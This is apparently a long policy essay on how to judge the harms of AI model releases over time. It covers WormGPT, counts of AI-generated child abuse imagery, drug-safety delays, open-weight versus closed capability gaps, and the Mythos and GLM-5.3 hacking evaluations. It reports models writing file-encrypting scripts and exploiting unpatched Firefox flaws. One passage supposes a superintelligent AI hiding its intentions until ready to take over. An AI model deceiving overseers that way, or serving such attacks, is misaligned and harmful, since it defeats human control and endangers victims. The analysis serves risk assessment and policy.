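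It is less clear how much harm WormGPT did. IBM wrote that criminals were already using it to defraud businesses by email, and its maker claimed about 200 paying customers, but Krebs on Security reports no particular victim. The two years therefore cover only the time from GPT-J's release to a criminal tool, and the time to a documented loss would be longer. But somebody may have misused GPT-J privately in its first summer. The known cases probably come from people who sell criminal tools, because sellers have to advertise, while people who build tools for themselves have every reason to keep quiet.

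WormGPT broadly fits the worked example, in which an average incident takes 30 months to become known, but a single case can't confirm the numbers. It also doesn't settle how much of the harm is attributable to GPT-J, since WormGPT's maker said that his tool was no different from any other uncensored AI.

WormGPT's maker closed the service in 2023, blaming the publicity, and others took over the name. Unit 42 found people selling a "WormGPT 4" from about 27 September 2025 at $50 a month, and in a test it produced a working script for encrypting a victim's files. Its sellers neither confirm nor deny that they use an adapted model, so they may be passing customers' requests to somebody else's chatbot with clever prompts. If WormGPT 4 is built on an open-weight model from 2023 or 2024, a retrospective on that model should count it, but the retrospective's author can't know this unless somebody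 identifies the model, even after waiting another five years.

### Stable Diffusion and the counts of abuse imagery

Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion in stages only 12 days apart, although more than 10,000 testers had already used the model through a chat server. The company's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* offered the first stage to researchers only. ActuIA reports that the company announced access for about 1,000 of them on 10 August 2022 and the public release on 22 August. After the public release, anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could download the model and run it at home, as Willison (2022) explained in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*.

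Producing child sexual abuse imagery is one of the gravest misuses of image generators. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the UK body that finds such material online and gets it removed, has the best long series of figures. It began monitoring AI in early 2023 and first recorded AI-generated material from reports to its hotline that May, nine months after Stable Diffusion's release. IWF (2023) announced in July that it had investigated 29 reports in the five weeks to 30 June and confirmed seven. Its chief executive said it was "not currently seeing these images in huge numbers" but called on the prime minister to act.

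A six-month retrospective on Stable Diffusion, in February 2023, would have found no cases in these figures, because the IWF hadn't yet recorded any. A one-year retrospective would have found seven confirmed web addresses. By October 2023, the IWF had also looked at a single forum on the dark web, a part of the internet that people reach through special software for anonymity. The IWF reported in *‘Worst nightmares’ come true as predators are able to make thousands of new images* that 2,978 of the 11,108 AI images its analysts examined from one month on that forum broke UK law. Nothing suggests that the amount of material had multiplied by hundreds since July. The main difference was that the analysts had searched for it in a place the public rarely reports from.

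| Period | What the IWF counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 24 May to 30 June 2023 | Confirmed web addresses | 7 |
| One month in 2023 | Illegal images on one forum | 2,978 |
| 2023 | Reports with abuse imagery, without the forum study | 42 |
| 2024 | Reports with realistic imagery | 193 |
| 2025 | Reports with realistic imagery | 491 |
| 2025 | Still images | 4,512 |
| 2025 | Videos | 3,443 |
| First half of 2026 | Still images | 6,310 |

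The 2023 figure of 42 comes from an IWF table, which lists nine further reports of drawings and other non-photographic material. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives the reports for 2024 and 2025. If the three years are roughly comparable, 2023 accounts for only about 6% of the reports the IWF recorded by the end of 2025. In the worked example, which uses delays I invented, a window of the same length would have caught about 45%, so the real reports were far more concentrated in the later years.

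The rise doesn't mean that Stable Diffusion itself has an extremely long latency. The counts combine material from all image generators without identifying which ones were used, and much of the later material must come from later and better models. Part of the rise also comes from how the material is found, since the IWF says its totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports.

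The choice of what to count also matters. The IWF assessed 15,036 AI-generated images and videos over 2024 and 2025, of which 8,029 were from 2025. Only 13 of the roughly 7,000 from 2024 were videos. In 2025 the number of still images fell by about a third, while videos rose more than 260-fold. Somebody who judged image generators at the end of 2025 by still images alone would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. The IWF's analysts suspect that offenders had moved from images to video.

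In the latest figures, for the first half of 2026, the IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated images, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, notes that the new figures leave out videos, so they are not comparable with the 2025 total of 8,029, which includes them. The monthly rate of still images was about 2.8 times that of 2025 but only about 1.8 times that of 2024, because 2025 was a low year.

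Children's own reports provide a separate count. Report Remove, a service that helps children get sexual images of themselves taken down, received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 involving images that the child believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that some of these may have been made with ordinary image editing. This count is a useful check on the others because it doesn't depend on where analysts search, but it gives even less information about which model, if any, was used.

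The delay before misuse appears also seems to have become shorter. The IWF says offenders began using several open video generators as soon as developers published them in 2025. By then, people who wanted to misuse such models already knew how to run them and where to share the results, so adoption and tool-building took much less time than in 2022. Someone who expects misuse to take nine months or more to surface, as it did with Stable Diffusion, could therefore wait too long to assess the next model of the same kind.

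British law has largely responded to the tool-building step. *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (bdnews24.com News Service, 2026) reports that the UK now makes it a crime to adapt an AI model to produce such material or to pass on a model built for it, and that offences involving hyper-realistic imagery can carry a sentence of up to five years. The government also plans to let approved bodies test whether models can produce it. The IWF wants the original developers to bear more of the duty, since UK law doesn't require them to test a model before release or to share the results. In October 2026 the IWF used its new figures to press the EU to act too, because AI-generated abuse imagery isn't yet illegal in every member state.

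### Late discoveries about medicines

Medicine has much better records of late-appearing harm than AI does. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010, according to their abstract, which the library blogger katheride reproduces in *Hot Topics*. They counted a safety event when the FDA or the maker withdrew a drug over safety, or the FDA added a boxed warning (its most prominent kind) or issued a safety communication. By February 2017, 71 of the drugs (32%) had had at least one safety event. Three of the 123 events were withdrawals.

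The median time from a drug's approval to its first event was 4.2 years. Only a quarter of the affected drugs had their first event within two and a half years, so someone who stopped looking then would have found a problem with about 8% of the 222 drugs. All of these drugs had already gone through clinical trials, which are much more systematic than anything a developer does before releasing a model.

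Even 4.2 years may be too short. A drug that the FDA approved at the end of 2010 was followed for only a little over six years, so the median leaves out any problems found later. Reviews with longer follow-up find longer delays. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an older study in which half of all new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions were identified* found that papers describing a set of very serious reactions appeared a median of 7.5 years after approval. Those were unusually bad cases, so the figure shouldn't be applied to ordinary side effects.

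Delays can also be shorter. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early on preliminary evidence between 2011 and 2020. Of these, 36 later had a safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. The study counted ordinary new warnings as well as boxed ones, and minor problems may turn up sooner. Even for drugs, the delay depends on which harms people count and how closely they are watching.

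Doctors and drug companies report side effects through established channels, and patients have no wish to hide them, whereas criminals hide what they do. That suggests AI misuse would take longer to come to light than drug side effects. But it could also appear sooner, because a side effect may take years of treatment to develop, while a model can write a phishing email in seconds, and criminals follow the news. The drug figures are good evidence that a year without reported harm can mislead careful people with good data, but they don't justify assuming that AI misuse takes 4.2 years to appear.

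### Can anyone disprove a claim of delayed harm?

An obvious objection is that if six months without reported misuse doesn't show that a release was safe, a critic can say the same after two years, and again after ten. No amount of good experience would count in the developer's favour, and the critic would never have to admit a mistake. People who have heard several years of warnings about AI models have some reason to be impatient with this reasoning.

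The objection applies to anyone who says only that harm may come later, but not to a critic who states in advance how many incidents to expect and how long they will take. For example, a critic might predict ten incidents with the delays in the worked example. If that prediction were right, there would be only a 0.6% chance that nobody would know of any incidents after two years. If nobody does know of any by then, the critic should concede that the prediction was wrong.

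The critic might answer that the average latency must be ten years, not two. With the same reporting delay, two silent years would then have a probability of about 25%, so they do not rule out the new claim. But the critic made this claim only after the old one failed, and others can hold that against the critic's judgement. The new claim is also testable, because five silent years would have a probability of only about 3%. Likewise, a developer that declares a release safe after six months should have to state how much of the harm it would have expected to see by then.

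Under-reporting is harder to deal with than delay. Suppose the critic expects ten incidents but thinks people will ever link only one in five of them to the model. On those numbers, there is a 14% chance that nobody will link any of them, however long the window. Waiting longer can't settle whether the critic is right, but better searching might, as it did when the IWF's analysts went to the forum instead of waiting for reports.

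## How long later events can be attributed to a release

Late misuse and slow reporting are reasons to wait before judging a release. But other developers release similar models in the meantime, so a growing share of the harm done with the first model would have happened without it. After five years, a judge may have a nearly complete list of incidents and still not know how many the release caused.

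### Gross harm, attributable harm and marginal risk

Gross harm is all harm done with the released model, including harm that would have happened without it. In principle, a judge can measure gross harm by counting incidents. Attributable harm excludes harm that would have happened anyway, so a judge can only estimate it.

Researchers debating open-weight models have drawn much the same distinction, which they call marginal risk. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that the relevant risk is what an open model adds to the risk from closed models and older technology, such as web search. They set out six steps for estimating it: specify the threat, estimate the existing risk without open models, identify existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, assess how easily people could defend against that added risk, and state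 the assumptions. They found that most research at the time was too incomplete to establish how large the marginal risk was. For instance, showing that a model can write a phishing email reveals little about marginal risk unless somebody also checks how well criminals manage without the model.

The framework mainly compares a model with what exists when it comes out. A retrospective also has to consider what came out afterwards, so it needs the counterfactual lead, which is how much sooner the release made a capability available than it would have been otherwise. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, in June 2026. Aspen Digital quotes XBOW, a company that uses AI to test clients' security, as saying that GLM-5.2 wasn't the next Mythos but would have been if it had come out half a year earlier. The same model would then have had a longer lead.

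### A six-month lead, followed for five years

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release brings a capability forward by six months. Criminals take time to adopt it, so incidents rise steadily from 0 to 10 a month over the first 24 months and then stay at 10. Without the release, a rival's equivalent model would have led to the same pattern of incidents six months later.

If *H*(*T*) is the harm accumulated by month *T* and *L* is the counterfactual lead in months, then the attributable harm is

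*H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* − *L*).

The second term is zero until month *L*, because without the release nobody would have had the capability before then. In this example, *H*(*T*) is 5*T*²/24 for the first 24 months and grows by 10 a month after that.

| Months since release | Gross harm | Expected without the release | Attributable harm | Attributable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 | 100% |
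| 12 | 30 | 7.5 | 22.5 | 75% |
| 24 | 120 | 67.5 | 52.5 | 44% |
| 30 | 180 | 120 | 60 | 33% |
| 60 | 480 | 420 | 60 | 12.5% |

A six-month window captures only an eighth of the 60 incidents that the release eventually adds. A five-year gross count, which includes incidents that would have happened without the release, is too high by a factor of eight.

A release can keep adding to harm after a rival's model arrives, even though anyone could then use the rival's model instead. In the example, 52.5 of the 60 attributable incidents happen after the rival's model arrives at month 6, so stopping the count there would miss most of them. By month 12, criminals have had a year to learn what the model can do and build tools for it, whereas without the release they would have had only six months. The rates of harm with and without the release become equal only at month 30, which is the 24 months of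 growth plus the six-month lead, so incidents after that add nothing to the attributable total.

In the long run, the total is the lead multiplied by the final rate, or 6 months × 10 incidents per month = 60 incidents. If the estimated lead is off by three months, the total is off by 30 incidents, or half.

The gross figures also depend on criminals staying with the released model. If they all switched to the rival's model in month 6, gross harm would stop at 7.5, but the release would still have given them a six-month head start and added 60 incidents. So a count of incidents involving one named model can be too low as well as too high.

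### Defences that improve by calendar date

The formula shifts all the harm by six months, along with defenders' response. This is correct if defenders start work only when criminals get the capability. If they then need 12 months to stop the misuse completely, the release might be followed by 30 incidents, all in the first year. Without the release, the same number would have happened between months 6 and 18. A judge at month 12 would find 22.5 attributable incidents, but a judge at month 18 or later would find none, because the release changed only when the harm happened.

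Defences may instead improve on a fixed date, regardless of what anyone releases. For example, a software company may have already scheduled an update that will block the attack from month 12. The release again leads to 30 incidents, whereas without it criminals could have used the attack only from month 6 to month 12, causing 7.5 incidents. The other 22.5 are permanently attributable to the release. Releasing a capability earlier is much worse in this case, because people get it while their targets are still vulnerable.

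An experiment on web browsers suggests that both kinds of defence matter. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested the "patch gap", the time between a developer publishing the code for a fix and users receiving the update. GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was given Firefox fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users. The model worked out the flaws and built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. The computing cost about $1,000 per version, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

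Firefox ships updates every week, which is about as close as software gets to improving on a fixed schedule. Yet six weeks of updates didn't stop the attacks, and the attacker learned from the repairs where to look. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, later fixed a previously unknown flaw that all the attacks on the latest versions had relied on. It learned of the flaw from the researchers, so this improvement came from someone having the model and wouldn't have happened on the same date otherwise.

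The evidence doesn't apply to all software. Ament and colleagues spent around $100,000 on similar attacks against Google Chrome without success. They also make no claim about whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders overall.

### Releases that speed up rivals

A judge will usually estimate the lead from when the next comparable model came out. That estimate is too short if the release helped the rival develop that model sooner.

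Suppose a rival's model appears six months after the release, but the rival would have needed 12 months on its own. At 10 incidents a month, a judge who uses the observed six months will attribute 60 incidents to the release in the long run. The correct figure is 120, because without the release nobody would have had the capability until month 12. The more a release speeds up its competitors, the more this method understates its harm.

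A release can speed up rivals through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House accused foreign developers of doing this without permission, but said the resulting models don't match the full performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always was, citing the cybersecurity abilities of GLM-5.1 as an example. If Lebovic is right, releasing a hosted model can shorten its own observed lead even if its developer never publishes the weights. The number of months is much harder to estimate, because a developer that distils also makes progress with its own researchers and computers.

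Restricting a release can also provoke rivals. The makers of OpenGPT-2 copied GPT-2 because OpenAI had withheld it. Even a rival that copies nothing learns from an announcement that such a model can be built.

### When every developer points to the others

Sometimes another developer would have released a similar model anyway, but every developer in a race can use that excuse at the same time.

Suppose three developers publish equivalent models at months 0, 2 and 4, and nobody else would have had one until month 24. At the incident rates from the earlier example, the first release adds 20 incidents in the long run, because it came two months before the second. The second and third releases add none, because an equivalent model was already out. Judged one at a time, the three releases account for 20 incidents, but if all three developers had held back, there would have been 240 fewer incidents.

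Each figure is correct for a different question. Zero is right for the third developer if it wants to know what its own decision changed, assuming the other two would have done the same anyway. A government deciding on a rule for all three should use 240.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result, can divide the 240 incidents among the developers. The calculation starts with no models, adds the three in every possible order, and averages how much harm each one adds. Here it gives about 97 incidents to the first developer, 77 to the second and 67 to the third. This stops responsibility from disappearing, but it is a convention for sharing blame and doesn't measure what any single decision caused.

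The excuse also fails if the other model isn't equivalent. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June 2026 GLM-5.2 won praise for matching Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as an agent, while the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anyone who wanted a quicker release could cite China's progress. But when the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested models on building attacks from known software flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, Opus 4.8 scored 38% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%.

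### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Three organisations regularly estimate how far the best open-weight models are behind the best closed ones. For a closed model with good safeguards, this gap is a rough guide to how long criminals must wait for an equally capable model without safeguards.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its estimate for hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest tasks need some technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest would normally need an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier.

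AISI also ran the models through "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It regards the network result as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer such simulations. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true gap may be a little smaller.

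CAISI reached a similar figure by another method. It uses item response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates task difficulty and model ability together, based on which models solved which tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) places the model's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and its overall ability level with that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. CAISI switched off the closed models' external safeguards for these tests. That makes sense for comparing ability, but the public can't use the closed models without those safeguards.

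The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available, found the last date on which the best model overall was not significantly better, and counted the days since. It reported an average gap of four months. This method slightly favours open-weight models, because it counts two models as equal when their scores are too noisy to separate them. Epoch AI's latest estimate for hacking alone is longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found that GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier.

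AISI returned to the question in December with *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which tested a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Moonshot had published the model's weights in November, about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. In July, AISI had warned that its figures couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that closed models made in spring 2026, but Kimi K3.1 Pro did repeat it, at least on these networks.

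| Published | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available each day | Overall | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | just under 7 months |
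| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | 6 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new simulated networks | about 5 months |

The estimates are fairly close given how different the methods are, but they don't establish a trend. AISI found that the gap on hacking narrowed after 2025 and then stayed about the same. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an overall gap of about three months in October 2025 and about four months in May 2026.

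All of these estimates could be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, which developers can't train for. Some testers may run open-weight models through services that degrade them, though, which would exaggerate the gap on private benchmarks. CAISI saw a hint of the same problem with GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model's coding between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own private software test. In the invented example, a lead of 4 to 7 months gives 40 to 70 attributable incidents in the long run, and doubling the lead doubles those figures.

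An average score can also hide the ability that matters most. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 on a test of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it never achieved the most serious result, making the target run any code the attacker likes. The most capable models did so for about 20 of the 41. Anyone judging a closed model by that kind of attack would have been wrong to treat the closed model's lead as over when Kimi K3 appeared.

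A cheap model that only equals last winter's closed models may still add harm, because more people can afford to use it. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run of AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Measuring the gap between models in months leaves out these price differences.

The effects of an open-weight release should usually be judged against the next open-weight release, not by the open–closed gap. Criminals who want a model without safeguards will turn to the next open-weight one, which may come much sooner than that gap suggests. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and Moonshot planned to publish the weights of the stronger Kimi K3 by 27 July. If Moonshot would have published Kimi K3 anyway, GLM-5.2's counterfactual lead in hacking was about six weeks. Such short leads make each release look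 nearly harmless, but together the releases between June and November took open-weight models from roughly the level of Opus 4.6 to that of Mythos 5.

### The adaptation period

A lead can also be useful, because when a developer or a few trusted users get a capability first, everybody else has some time to prepare before it spreads. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, called this time an "adaptation buffer" in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*. She argued that because capabilities tend to get cheaper and spread, governments should focus on using this time well instead of trying to stop the spread permanently. AISI now describes the open–closed gap as preparation time for defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders first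 to give them time to prepare.

If the preparation works, attributable harm can be negative. Suppose a developer gives a model only to defenders, none of whom misuses it, and an open-weight equivalent is released at month 6, as it would have been anyway. Misuse then grows as in the earlier example and would reach 120 incidents by month 30. If the defenders' early work prevents a quarter of them, the harm attributable to the restricted release is −30 incidents. At month 6, attributable harm would still have been zero, because there had been no attacks to prevent. A retrospective that ends when the open-weight model is released will therefore miss the main benefit of holding a model back.

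Critics doubt that defenders can use the time. Papadatos, who thinks the industry shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. On this view, a gap of 4 to 7 months may be plenty for a browser company but almost nothing for an organisation with old equipment and few security staff. The Firefox experiment also suggests that once attackers have a capable model too, they can target people who haven't yet updated by using the repairs that defenders with early access publish.

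Most defenders also have no early access, so they can do only ordinary security work until a capable model reaches the public. An open-weight release may give them one. Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more, which Papadatos considers overstated. Anyone who credits an open-weight release with such benefits should subtract those that would have come anyway, as with harms. If Kimi K3 was only six weeks away, defenders would soon have had a stronger model without GLM-5.2.

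## Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3: verdicts that shifted within months

Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to give selected defenders a head start, which ended in late August 2026 when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. From April onwards, people gave verdicts on both releases, some after only a few weeks.

### The sequence of events

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic has its first Mythos-class models |
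| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and shares it with partners |
| 22 May | Anthropic publishes the partners' first results |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 goes to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group |
| About 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 but delays its weights |
| About 28 August | Z.ai publishes the weights |
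| 29 September | Anthropic publishes its tests of GLM-5.3 |
| 6 October | Nathan Lambert argues that little has changed |
| 21–22 October | Emergency fixes for PHP and GitLab |
| 30 October | Lambert partly revises his argument |

Two of these dates are approximate. Z.ai promised that the weights would follow two weeks after its announcement, and Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, lists the model under August. Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, wrote on 19 June that the government had acted "last Friday".

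The government had intervened before. By early May, the White House was opposing Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to another 70 companies, according to Lawfare, citing the Wall Street Journal. Lawfare found this odd because the White House hadn't objected to OpenAI offering a similarly capable model more openly. The June restriction seems to have been brief. *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* expresses hope for a government that acts fast on a concern and equally fast once somebody has dealt with it. Anthropic didn't choose every limit on who could use its models, so it shouldn't get all the credit or blame for those limits when people judge its caution.

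### Two months or four months

On 21 October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's record in a post on X. He was replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised Anthropic's response to the backlash over its leaked AI safety bill. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. One was to withhold Mythos-class models from the general public for four months, from February until June, when stronger safeguards were ready.

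Someone who starts the clock at the April announcement gets only two months. Both figures are correct, and other reasonable choices give others.

| From | To | Length | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 9 June | 3.3 to 4.2 months | How long Anthropic had such a model without selling it to the public |
| 7 April | 9 June | 2.1 months | How long partners had one before the public did |
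| 7 April | About 28 August | 4.7 months | Partners' head start on people with open weights |
| 9 June | About 28 August | 2.6 months | How long the public had Fable 5 before GLM-5.3's weights |

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", so it makes sense for him to count from February. But a developer needs time to test a finished model before selling it, so Anthropic would probably have spent some of the weeks between February and April on testing anyway.

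For defenders, the period is measured from April, when access began, and even the 4.7 months applies only to the partners. The June release helped most other security teams much less than the model's general ability would suggest, because of Fable 5's safeguards.

Amodei's defence is that Anthropic gave up revenue for the sake of safety. This is decent evidence of the company's sincerity, but it doesn't show that the delay protected anyone. Judging that requires knowing what the partners did with the time.

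### Thousands of flaws and 75 patches

Anthropic called the partners' work Project Glasswing. By 22 May, about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in important software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

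Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and whose maintainers are often volunteers, and reported on them in much more detail.

| Serious flaws in open-source projects, 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked so far, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Of those, real flaws | 1,587 |
| Of those, confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
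| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 include some reports that people hadn't checked, because a few maintainers asked for them at once.

On 8 June, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and said Mythos was no better at finding flaws than other models. He thought there was "something fishy" about the data, and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details.

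Schneier was right about the patches. The 75 patched flaws were 14% of the serious flaws that maintainers knew about, and about 1% of the possible serious flaws that Mythos Preview flagged. Criminals can exploit a flaw until users install a fix, so a count of discoveries is a poor measure of how much safer anyone is.

But the figures covered only the first 45 days after the announcement. Software companies and researchers usually keep a new flaw secret for up to 90 days to allow time for a fix, so a maintainer who received a report on 7 April still had half that time left. Anthropic gave this as one reason for the low number. It also thought it was missing some fixes made without public notice, and it admitted that its reports were adding to the load on overworked maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down.

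Anthropic wrote that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. The true average is probably a good deal longer, since only flaws already patched have a known repair time. If two weeks were typical of all 530 reported flaws, many more than 75 should have had patches by 22 May, unless Anthropic had sent most of its reports in the last few days before that date.

The need for secrecy also explains why Anthropic withheld details, although outsiders can't check its claims without them. Anthropic called published flaws "a lagging indicator" of what AI models can do. In June, nobody could have settled Schneier's suspicion about the data without putting users of unpatched software at risk.

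Schneier's claim that Mythos was no better than other models has less support, and his post includes no comparison of its own. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. In US government tests, it was also much better than Claude Opus 4.8 at building attacks from known flaws.

In September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that Glasswing had given defenders a head start, and again cited more than 10,000 flaws found. By then, a count of patches would have been much more informative. By 20 August, about a week before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, the 90 days had run out for every flaw that Anthropic had reported by its May update.

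### False alarm or useful warning?

Other critics in June thought the danger itself was exaggerated. Axios pointed out on 23 June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos, often more cheaply. The security company Aisle said its AI tools were beating Mythos in several tests, and OpenAI had a specialised model that outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks.

This weakens the case for treating Mythos as a unique weapon, but it isn't very reassuring about the risk. If several companies could do the same within three months of the announcement, criminals were likely to get the ability sooner. Anthropic had said in May that public models could already find many flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones, and that other companies would soon match Mythos.

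The security researcher Joshua Saxe argued in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that policymakers have to ask whether attackers or defenders gain more from each form of release. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) added that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check software before releasing it. He supported this with the longer record of AI tools for deceiving people, which had been widely available for a few years without revolutionising crime.

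A few years is a much better window than a few weeks, but Saxe's evidence is about persuading people to hand over passwords, which criminals could already do well. Finding and exploiting flaws in software takes rarer skills, so AI could make more of a difference there.

Forecasters who expected trouble were mostly vague about when it would come. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, wrote on 28 April that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would probably increase "over the next months". Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, suggested in July that widespread flaws might again become the main cause of incidents, as they were in January 2003. That month, a computer worm led the investment bank where Healey worked to disconnect from the internet for a week. Healey's prediction is more specific about the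 kind of harm, but it has no date or number.

*Open Questions On Open Weights*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, asks whether it matters if such forecasts are hard to test. It argues that people can't safely wait to see whether a superintelligent AI would try to take over, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. But they can wait to see how much damage criminals do with open weights, because that damage would be visible and limited, though it might cost billions of dollars. This is a good reason to wait before judging the hacking risk. However, victims would suffer the damage in the meantime, and nobody can take back the weights if the release goes badly.

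### GLM-5.3 and its two-week delay

On 14 August, Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners would get access in controlled environments (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026).

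Two weeks is long enough to run tests and perhaps fix a few urgent problems, but defenders usually allow 90 days to repair a single flaw. Z.ai said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, so the partners could hardly have repaired everything in time.

Some of the safeguards also depended on Z.ai hosting the model. Z.ai had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it couldn't control how people modified or used the model once it was published.

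Z.ai's own tests supported its claim to rival Mythos 5 at finding flaws. An August newsletter from DeepLearning.AI, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, gives scores of 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Mythos 5 on one benchmark. On another, which tests whether a model can exploit flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, more than twice GLM-5.2's score but well below Mythos 5's 78%.

The newsletter shows that little was settled in the first week. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned on 17 August that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The newsletter said in response that tests of earlier open-weight models suggested the alarm might be exaggerated, citing Kimi K3. But Kimi K3 had scored only 32.2% on the benchmark for exploiting flaws, so it was weak evidence about GLM-5.3.

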